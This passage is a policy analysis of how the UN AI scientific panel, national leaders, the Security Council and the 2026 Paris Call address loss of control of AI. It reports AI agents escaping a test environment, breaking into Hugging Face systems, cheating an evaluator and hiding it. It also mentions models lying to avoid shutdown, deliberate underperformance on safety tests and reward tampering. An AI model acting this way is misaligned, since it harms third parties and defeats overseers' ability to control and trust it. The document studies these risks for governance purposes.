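The report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers subjects from crop forecasts to AI toys. The panel's 40 members finished it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They describe it as a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. One member, Balaraman Ravindran, had defended India for putting existential risk low on its summit's agenda, and his name on the report doesn't show that he agrees with its statements on control.

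The panel dealt with alignment in section 3.4, alongside cyberattacks and AI's harm to the environment. It listed four prominent alignment risks: bias, deception that an AI system initiates, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and loss of control. The panel did not indicate in this list that losing control of a system might be much harder to undo than, for example, bias in a hiring tool. It also gave loss of control far less space than cyberattacks, which have their own long box. But it stated without hedging that ensuring agents "remain controllable" as they become more capable is an unsolved problem.

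Section 2.6, on AI agents, is blunter. The panel writes that as systems gain more freedom to act, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly", and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. No summit declaration has described the risk so directly. However, the panel does not say how large the risk was to begin with, so it could still be small after growing significantly.

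The panel gave two reasons for concern about loss of control. One is that overseers have no reliable way to detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. The other is that AI now helps to build AI. Developers reportedly use it to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. The panel thought faster progress would make it harder for people to control systems that might eventually outsmart them.

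The executive summary, the part officials are most likely to read, says that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" but does not use the phrase "loss of control". On its own, the summary would therefore count as "described".

The report's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but it does not mention that experts disagree widely about loss of control. It gives seven examples of subjects on which science cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, biological misuse and the environment. Loss of control is not among them, although nobody has a reliable estimate of its likelihood.

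### Deception, catastrophe and safeguards

The panel defined deception as systematically misleading people or other agents about a system's "knowledge, plans or capabilities". It wrote that this was "increasingly observed in practice" and gave the example of models that lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. The panel was more careful in the executive summary, where it wrote that models had violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown "in laboratory settings". An official who read only the first passage might think that chatbots in everyday use were already lying to avoid being shut down.

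Deception also makes safety tests less reliable. The second International AI Safety Report had already warned that a model may do badly on them on purpose. The panel discussed two ways to look for deception. Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes out, but this works only if that reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. They can also train a second program on the model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. For a closed model, outsiders can do this only if the company gives them deeper access than usual.

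Companies rarely have to give that access. They design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. The panel concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", unlike in medicine and aviation, where independent assessors check the product.

That passage partly answers Salvaggio's complaint that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who make it. He also praised the report's line calling design and deployment decisions "the primary drivers of harm", but that line comes from the part about persuasion and manipulation. In the sentence on losing control of agents, the panel wrote that systems "are granted greater agency" but did not say who grants it.

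The executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first example is misuse by novices who turn to AI for fraud, cyberattacks or biotechnology, and its second is loss of control. The report says only that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In a United Nations press release, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is a bigger claim than the report's, because an agent can break an instruction without causing a catastrophe.

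According to its web page, the central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards are failing to keep pace with capabilities. The best support for this is the panel's discussion of human oversight. Nobody has yet turned oversight into a requirement that an inspector could measure, with rules on when a person must intervene, whether the person can reverse an agent's actions, and who is accountable. Adding a human reviewer to every step "does not automatically improve outcomes", and the panel would rather assign people to tasks that need ethical judgement or that no machine can check.

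This is awkward for the governments that promised "robust human oversight" in the Global Digital Compact. A ministry could keep that promise by having a clerk approve 500 automated decisions a day, with no time to catch a bad one. The panel gave governments good reason to doubt that asking for oversight is enough, though it did not say that oversight had failed.

### Evidence that may arrive too late

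The panel's main policy argument is what it calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before making decisions with large consequences, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report for this idea, and Bengio leads both groups, so they did not reach it independently.

The dilemma is worse for AI than for most technologies because the systems being studied change so fast. The panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, if a government studied agents for two years before passing a law, the agents would by then complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long as when the study began. Even excellent evidence would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

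The argument is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but alone it would justify acting on almost any frightening idea that nobody has disproved. It also doesn't establish which measures a government should take, and banning a harmless technology would be a costly mistake. The argument best supports measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce more evidence, such as independent testing, public databases of incidents and monitoring of AI systems after their release. The panel discusses all of these and calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

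The panel's mandate did not allow it to recommend policies to governments, but it came close in places. It wrote that agentic AI "demands action", and that frameworks for liability, oversight and incident reporting should ensure that society does not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Read literally, the second statement would rule out a whole class of AI systems. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had made similar demands, but they were free to recommend policies.

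### The Geneva dialogue of 6 and 7 July

Governments first discussed the report at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva five days after the report was released. The day before the Dialogue opened, the UN's news service asked whether AI could benefit humanity without causing "catastrophic harm", in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

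António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the meeting by asking whether humanity would shape AI "or let it shape us". According to *UN Chief* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, he picked out three of the panel's warnings: that people are taking up AI very quickly, that power over it is gathering in a handful of firms and states, and that it is eroding truth. Loss of control was not among them, although his question could easily refer to it. IANS also listed stronger human oversight of AI as one of the meeting's aims.

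Xinhua's report on the close of the dialogue covered a similar range of subjects, mostly concerns about misuse and access. Guterres wanted any future agreement to prioritise safety, especially for children. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes of women and girls. Participants called for human rights safeguards, a narrower digital divide and a move "from abstract ethics to concrete implementation".

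News reports of a two-day meeting leave out most of what people said, so a government may have raised loss of control without the reports mentioning it. The subject would have fit in the strand on safe and secure AI. Finlay (2026), who co-led that strand, took a more urgent tone than the opening speeches in a commentary published on 21 September, the same day as the panel's brief. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, she warned that the risks of AI were "at our front door".

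### The brief on AI agents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had said that its briefs might cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, though it left room for other pressing issues. The incident evidently changed its plans. The panel based the brief on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research, and released an advance unedited version as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

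In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". He said all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". These conditions match the three factors in the second International AI Safety Report. The table applies them to the incident, and its last column is an inference about who could have prevented each one.

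| Condition | In the incident | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned goal | The agents broke rules and hid what they had done | The developer, through training |
| The capability to pursue it | The agents were good enough at cyberattacks to enter real systems | The developer, by choosing which abilities to train |
| An environment that allows it | The safeguards did not hold them | The developer, other companies and regulators |

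"Not a laboratory" here means that the agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, although they were in another company's tests at the time. In many earlier experiments, researchers had built a situation to see whether a model would misbehave, and the harm was simulated. Here the evaluators wanted the agents to practise cybersecurity but did not intend them to attack Hugging Face.

Under the panel's own definition, a failure to direct, constrain or stop a system is enough to count as loss of control. Whether the incident qualifies is debatable, because OpenAI failed to constrain the agents for a time, but people did stop them. The panel more cautiously called the incident a warning of "one possible route to loss of human control". The incident clearly does not meet the Safety Report's definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

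The panel traced the goals to training. It discussed reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring. It found that greater capability can help a misaligned system find such loopholes and conceal its actions.

The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the lack of an estimate as reassuring. It warned that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones. More capable agents might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

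This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that control will fail either, as the panel accepted. The brief records that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely. The July report omits this disagreement.

The press release is more dramatic than this, declaring that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which one incident can suggest but not establish. The UN's news service then made it worse. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) instead describes "current firewalls", a particular security tool, as "unravelling".

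The panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous failures, but made no recommendations. These fields report incidents, let outsiders investigate and use several layers of protection. Shared reporting would be especially useful for AI because no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The panel also suggested that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security", a phrase diplomats associate with the Security Council, which Bengio addressed two days later.

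### Corporate failure or misalignment

On 6 October, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson published an objection to the brief. They argue that the panel presented corporate misbehaviour as "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes", even though "tried-and-tested corporate liability" was already available.

They first question the panel's choice of case, arguing that by starting with an incident that involved agents, the panel assumed that agents had created a new kind of problem. They see the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. In their view, the panel should have asked who built and deployed the system, and what incentives that company had to be careful or careless.

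They also deny that the system malfunctioned, saying it did "exactly what it was built to do". They argue that agents will take harmful shortcuts if a developer gives them a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They accept that the brief recommends no single safeguard and describes several layers of protection, but say it then concentrates on alignment and technical controls. They also see companies across the industry presenting their own poor testing as startling machine behaviour, which advertises how powerful their models are.

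Tucker and colleagues argue that the brief's language makes this worse. The panel explains early on that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand, but later describes agents "recognising a safety conflict" and says that some "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group. Tucker and colleagues regard the text agents write to themselves and each other as plausible output that reveals no intentions.

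They also think the panel relied unnecessarily on a contested story about catastrophe. A company that breaks into another company's systems can be held liable whether or not AI might one day cause human extinction. Finally, they criticise the panel as opaque.

The panel addressed the company's role, so the charge that it overlooked that role is too strong. According to its press release, the "immediate lesson" is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The brief attributes the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training, testing, access and controls. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, said in the same release that safeguards must cover "both the AI itself and the system around it".

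But Tucker and colleagues are right about the emphasis. The press release does not name who overlooked those practices. It then moves to a "more insidious and grave concern", that training can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own". Readers will remember the second point, in which the agents are the ones acting. The panel could easily have named OpenAI in the first point, since the company had already disclosed its part.

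Their claim that the system worked as built is weaker. Training produced the behaviour, but OpenAI presumably did not want its agents to break into Hugging Face or deceive an evaluator, so the behaviour still counts as misalignment. The two sides agree more than they seem to about how the behaviour arose, and disagree mostly about what to call it and what to fix first. Better security might have contained these agents without changing what they would do the next time someone made a mistake, while better training alone would leave the weak security in place.

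"Willingly" is a poor choice because it implies a motive that nobody can observe. The panel had warned in July that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect its actual reasoning. But the agents' actions are also evidence of misalignment. They entered another company's systems, which would be just as worrying if they had written nothing.

The choice of case is easier to defend. The incident was recent and serious, and both companies and an outside investigator had documented it. Few other failures of AI agents are as well documented.

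Liability is the most practical part of the dispute. The panel described it as "one established way" to make those responsible pay some of the costs of unsafe activity, but saw difficulties in proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm. The Hugging Face incident is a fairly easy case because the developer and the victim are both known. Assigning liability would be harder if a hospital were harmed by an agent that one company had built on another's model and run on a third's computers. If the damage exceeded the three companies' combined assets, no court could make them pay for all of it.

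Recent legal commentary suggests that the law is less ready than "tried-and-tested" implies. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds "essential legal liability gaps", especially for the developers of models. Both support the panel's doubts about existing law and Tucker and colleagues' view that liability deserves more attention. Governments could start closing those gaps without first agreeing on how likely a loss of control is.

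## Leaders' statements and the Security Council in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, heads of government began to write about AI systems bypassing their safeguards as something that had already happened. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September, describes loss of control without using the term. The Paris Call of 9 November uses the term, which no earlier summit declaration or General Assembly resolution on AI had done. Between the two calls, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the UN Security Council about the same risk. The United States told the Council that it wanted no new global body for AI. Neither the United States nor China was on the first published list of signatories for either text.

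The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 annual debate. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. Days before the session, António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality.

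### The Call for Control

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, led the Call for Control, which is on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The one-page text counts as "described". The leaders write that "we have seen capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards", exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorised access to real systems.

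In that sentence the leaders reported events without hedging, whereas governments had written at Bletchley that risks "may arise" and in Seoul that they "could be posed". The leaders published the Call on the same day as the UN scientific panel's brief on the OpenAI incident. They did not name OpenAI or any other company, so the AI systems seem to act alone. Tucker and colleagues objected to the same thing in the panel's brief.

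The leaders were more careful about the future. They wrote that "leading scientists and executives are warning" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, but did not make that prediction themselves. They then declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". On its own, that sentence would count as "principle only". The word "remain" also implies that people are already in control, which is slightly awkward after a report of systems getting past their safeguards.

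The Call asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. Only a government can make such testing mandatory, but the leaders did not promise to require it in their own countries. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

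The leaders' boldest request is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". In 2024 the UN advisory body had treated uncontrollable AI as a possible reason to reconsider a new agency. In 2026 leaders from 20 countries took up that question again, without mentioning the advisory body.

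The institution the leaders proposed would be fairly weak. It could call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but they did not propose giving it the power to stop anyone from building the model. It would also need agreed thresholds, which the Seoul ministers' plan had not produced.

### Who signed the Call, and the question of France

The Call launched with 22 signatories, who were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries. Finland had two signatories, its president and its prime minister. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries.

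Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan also signed the Call. In New Delhi, defenders of the summit's agenda had suggested that poorer countries cared more about access to AI than about extreme risks. The Call addresses both concerns by asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access" to the benefits.

Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted on 23 September that France was not on the launch list and that Britain, Japan, India and South Korea had not signed either. The French minister for AI had not commented, and the magazine cautioned that a missing signature is not the same as opposition. French opposition seems unlikely, because France's foreign minister chaired the Security Council's meeting that same day and asked for global rules on AI.

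The Call for Control stayed open to other leaders after its launch. By 10 November, France, Britain and Japan had signed the Paris Call, which credits the Call for Control with helping to lay "the groundwork for concrete cooperation". This expresses some approval, much like the Paris summit's praise for Bletchley in 2025, but the Paris Call does not adopt the Call for Control's demands.

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the Call but wanted much more. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, asked every country to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement. The institute wrote that "22 countries" had adopted the Call, but the correct number is 20. Aguirre claimed that the companies "have already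 lost control of their products". That is at least arguable for the summer's incidents under the UN panel's definition, but wrong under the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report.

### How France brought the subject to the Security Council

The Security Council had discussed AI before, but the meeting of 23 September was its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. France held the Council's presidency that month and could choose the topic.

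France's case for involving the Council was mostly about misuse. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This was a sensible approach because diplomats on the Council are used to threats with an attacker behind them, and a system that escapes its developer might have none. France's case grew stronger on the day of the meeting, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

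The meeting was a briefing, where invited speakers addressed the Council and governments then gave their own views without having to negotiate a shared text. The governments' speeches are therefore better evidence of what each one thinks than a declaration would be, but a speech by one government commits no other government.

### What the four speakers said

Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI agents from leading companies had broken their instructions and tried to avoid detection. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said, according to Stanciuc. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists his three main threats as catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements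 to promote AI that is safe by design.

Bengio called for licences for frontier AI, going further than the panel he co-chairs, which may not recommend policies. The panel had given no timing for a severe loss of control, but Bengio told ambassadors that "the dangers are real and imminent", referring to the dangers in general. An ambassador could easily have taken both statements for the panel's position.

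Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He answered people who suspect that companies exaggerate the dangers of their products as advertising by saying that independent experts had confirmed the summer's behaviour.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report. The wording is broad enough to cover passive loss of control. According to Xinhua's summary, he also proposed that companies should not build a system unless they can give strong evidence that people can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's own tests that summer would probably not have met this standard. The scientists at Ditchley had demanded something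 similar in 2023, but they wanted regulators to judge the evidence. Xinhua's summary does not specify who would judge it under Altman's rule.

Altman said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that democratic governments had to shape those decisions, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic named two major risks: misuse, such as to make biological weapons, and loss of control if AI advances faster than its developers can control it. He said AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. His requests were the most specific of the four. He wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. He also wanted global standards for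 testing models for both misuse and loss of control. Governments had come closest to such standards in Seoul, with their plan for thresholds.

Clément Delangue is the chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. He was the least alarmed by AI itself. He thought the biggest danger was an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He warned against science-fiction imagery and against describing AI as if it were a person. His remedy was openness, including a requirement to share the full record of what an agent did, which would help anyone investigating an incident. Hugging Face makes money from open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in this remedy, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have one in rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

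### How five governments answered

| Government | On control | On who should make the rules |
|---|---|---|
| France | Capabilities must not outrun people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks | Countries together, within the UN |
| United Kingdom | Companies cannot be left to prevent a disaster | Countries together, with one set of global standards |
| China | Governments should prepare for risks from within AI, and humans should keep the final decision in military uses | The UN as the main channel, with each country free to choose its technology |
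| Russia | Human control of AI's functions comes first | Each state for itself, with talks between governments by consensus |
| United States | Worries about control are no reason to pause | No new global structure |

Britain accepted the warning most openly. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that the companies were "telling us in stark terms" that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added. Three years earlier, a British government discussion paper had called loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Miliband promised to make the control of AI central to the G20's discussions in 2027, when Britain will lead that group of large economies.

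Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the situation to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. He concluded that countries should regulate AI together. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, adds that he wanted stronger safeguards and a global mechanism for governing AI.

Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States in New York, had dismissed "speculative risks" in New Delhi in February. In New York he took concern about control seriously enough to answer it, but said it was "not a reason to pause" development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News. He also warned that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. The day before, President Trump had rejected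 any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre noted.

He seems to object to international bodies more than to the subject. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among that week's developments. The United States could apparently accept an agreement on such incidents with one rival while refusing one that included every country.

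China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spent much of his speech on access to technology. He attacked exclusive "cliques" that force countries to take sides, and praised open-source AI. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he also called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's "endogenous and derivative risks" (内生和衍生风险), roughly those that arise inside the technology and those that follow from it. Loss of control would be an endogenous risk, but so would an ordinary software fault, which makes the phrase about as vague as Bletchley's "issues of control". In Xinhua's account, military AI was the only subject on which Fu asked for humans to keep the final decision.

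At another Security Council debate two months later, on 24 November, he mentioned the same two kinds of risk and added that AI must always stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026). This time he did not limit the demand to weapons. He did not suggest, at least in this summary, that control might fail, so his statement would count as "principle only" if it were a declaration.

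Russia's deputy ambassador also put human control first. According to 尚 and 谭, he said the way to minimise AI's risks was to ensure that people control what it does, with each state deciding on its own domestic controls. Under that approach, a model that escaped in a country with weak controls could still cause damage in a country with strict ones. Bengio, by contrast, had told the Council that no single country could contain the risks.

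Many leaders in New York were talking about control over the use of weapons. ABC News described the key question for most of them as whether humans or machines should make life-and-death decisions. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned the General Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. Counting speeches that mention "control" would therefore exaggerate how many governments raised the risk of losing control of AI itself.

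### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people, including heads of government, company leaders and researchers, took part in Paris or by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a different text from the 2025 Paris summit statement.

The Paris Call counts as "named". Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a particular focus on misuse and on "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The phrase does not qualify the risk with "may" or "potential". The "or" between autonomy and misalignment also allows for passive loss of control, which does not require misalignment.

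| Subject | Promise | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers will build fail-safe mechanisms that also work during training and internal use | They cover only operations "within their control" |
| Outside evaluation | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts | "Where appropriate", "proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice |
| Publication | Signatories will publish evaluation findings in a standard format and build a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
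| Incidents | Signatories are committed to sharing information and to early warning | For control incidents, they only "recognize the value" of better reporting |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Only for systemic risks, "on reasonable grounds" |
| Liability | Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage | No promise to change the law |

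The shutdown promise also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the Seoul ministers had left out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a promise limited to released products would not have covered them.

But the words "within their control" leave a bigger gap. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers but not a copy that has spread to somebody else's, and an escaped system is what people most need to stop. The developers may have included the phrase simply because no company can promise to shut down a machine it has no access to. It also protects companies such as Mistral, which publish models for others to download and run. The developers acknowledged the danger of people stripping the safeguards from such models, but promised nothing specific about it. They also agreed only to have a way of shutting a model down, not on when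 to use it, whereas the companies' commitments in Seoul had included a condition for stopping.

The promise on outside evaluation has the most hedges. A developer will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that refusing them is consistent with its existing practice. A few lines earlier, in much firmer language, all the signatories committed themselves to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" and to independent evaluation by third parties. But the standards are those that national authorities have "established or recognized", so the commitment to comply requires nothing in a country without any.

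The signatories of the Paris Call see value in sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. This is a useful category because it treats a failure of control as something that might need reporting even if it causes no damage. But the signatories did not define a control incident. The term might cover an agent that keeps running for ten seconds after being told to stop, or only one that breaks into another company. The signatories also agreed only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Seven weeks earlier, Bengio had asked the Security Council for a common definition and a shared mechanism, and he has so far received neither.

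Critics of the UN panel would welcome some of the wording on liability. Governments recognised that legal frameworks should make responsibility clear when an AI system causes large-scale damage, including across borders. They wanted to protect the people affected and give companies legal certainty. They also promised to protect whistleblowers from legal and professional retaliation, without mentioning certainty for companies in that part of the text.

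### Whether it lacks teeth

Stanciuc reported the next day that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, had complained that the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement. She noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. It also has no deadlines and no consequences for signatories that do nothing.

The complaint is mostly fair. A declaration cannot be legally binding, but governments could have named a date or a threshold, and the Seoul commitments had included a deadline that let a watchdog grade each company. Still, outsiders will be able to check parts of the Paris Call, such as whether a government has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and whether there is a public repository of test results. The New Delhi Declaration, nine months earlier, had included no safety measures that outsiders could check in this way.

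### Three lists of signatories

Official pages and news reports disagree about who signed the Paris Call, mainly because signatories kept arriving.

| List | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
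| Government.nl, morning of 10 November | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Stanciuc, evening of 10 November | The first six | The same ten as on the Canadian list |

According to the Canadian page, the text was still open and the list would change. The page also names four civil society supporters, including Bengio's organisation, LawZero, while the Dutch page names none. It is unclear whether Sakana AI, a Japanese company, withdrew its signature or the Dutch government left it out by mistake. The Dutch page also dates all nine governments' signatures to 9 November, although three of them were not on the Canadian list that day.

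Google and Meta did not sign, so the Paris Call covers only some of the leading developers. Of the 20 countries whose leaders launched the Call for Control, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were on either official list. Germany, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among those missing. They may not have been at the meeting, and a government that had already signed one text on the subject had less reason to hurry with another.

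Britain signed the Paris Call without the United States, though the two countries had taken the same side on the previous two summit declarations. The Call has more of the practical detail that Britain had found lacking in the 2025 Paris statement.

### What the Paris Call makes of Evian

The Paris Call credited several earlier efforts. Two came from the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies: the Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, and an AI meeting in Evian, France, where the group met in 2026. The others were the companies' commitments in Seoul, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control.

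The signatories quoted nothing from Evian, so their reference shows that they found the G7's work useful, but not whether the G7 had mentioned loss of control. Firm wording from Evian would be surprising, because the United States belongs to the G7 and opposes global governance.

The signatories' list omits the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration, the summit texts that the most governments had endorsed. From Seoul, it includes the companies' promises but not the ministers' statement, although only the ministers had written about AI that evades oversight. Building on the promises made sense because companies had already accepted them and were also signing the Paris Call.

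### Guterres's framework and Burnham's compact

Two more appeals followed in late November, both directed at more than the small group that had signed in Paris. On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

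He gave more detail to the Security Council the next day. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted companies to be held to account, as governments do with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. His statement that humans must "always retain control" was about life-and-death decisions in war, and he again urged states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

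Guterres thought the two new UN bodies could help build this cooperation, because the Global Dialogue gives every country a voice and the scientific panel gives them all the same evidence. Neither can impose a framework, so states would have to write one. His deadline is tight by UN standards, since the General Assembly needed almost a year to settle how the panel and the dialogue would work. He had already given his farewell address to world leaders in September, so another secretary-general will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

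On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

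The two requests differ in what governments would have to accept. Burnham starts with a widely supported principle. China and Russia had both just told the Security Council that humans should control AI, so either could probably sign a statement saying so. Guterres asked for specific measures, including baselines, methods of verification and an overseer that governments do not run. Russia wants each state to decide on its own controls, and the United States rejects global governance, so both would have trouble accepting those measures. Burnham will face the same difficulty when he turns to independent checks.

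He will need some of the governments that have held back so far. The G20 has 19 member countries, plus the European Union and the African Union. Eight of those countries had a leader or minister on the Call for Control's launch list or a signature on the Paris Call by 10 November: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Türkiye. The other 11 include the United States, China, Russia and India.

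## What governments say in their own laws and policies

A government may endorse a declaration that doesn't mention loss of control because it doesn't believe in the risk, or because it believes in the risk but accepted the omission to reach an agreement. Its own laws and policies help to show which, because it doesn't have to negotiate them with other governments. The EU, China and Britain had all written about loss of control at home before they endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so disbelief doesn't explain their endorsements. The United States had described the risk under President Biden but stopped under President Trump, so its endorsement was consistent with its policy at home.

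| Government | Text | Reading | Closest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive order, October 2023 | Described | "evasion of human control or oversight" |
| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Principle only | Research on AI control |
| United States | Executive order, June 2026 | Silent | "advanced cyber capabilities" |
| United States | National security memorandum, June 2026 | Principle only | "steerable, and controllable" |
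| European Union | Code of Practice, July 2025 | Named | "loss of control" |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute's trends report, December 2025 | Named | "loss of control" |
| China | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Principle only | AI "always remains under human control" |
| China | Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Principle only | 安全可控, "safe and controllable" |
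| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Named | 防范失控, "preventing loss of control" |

### The American order of October 2023

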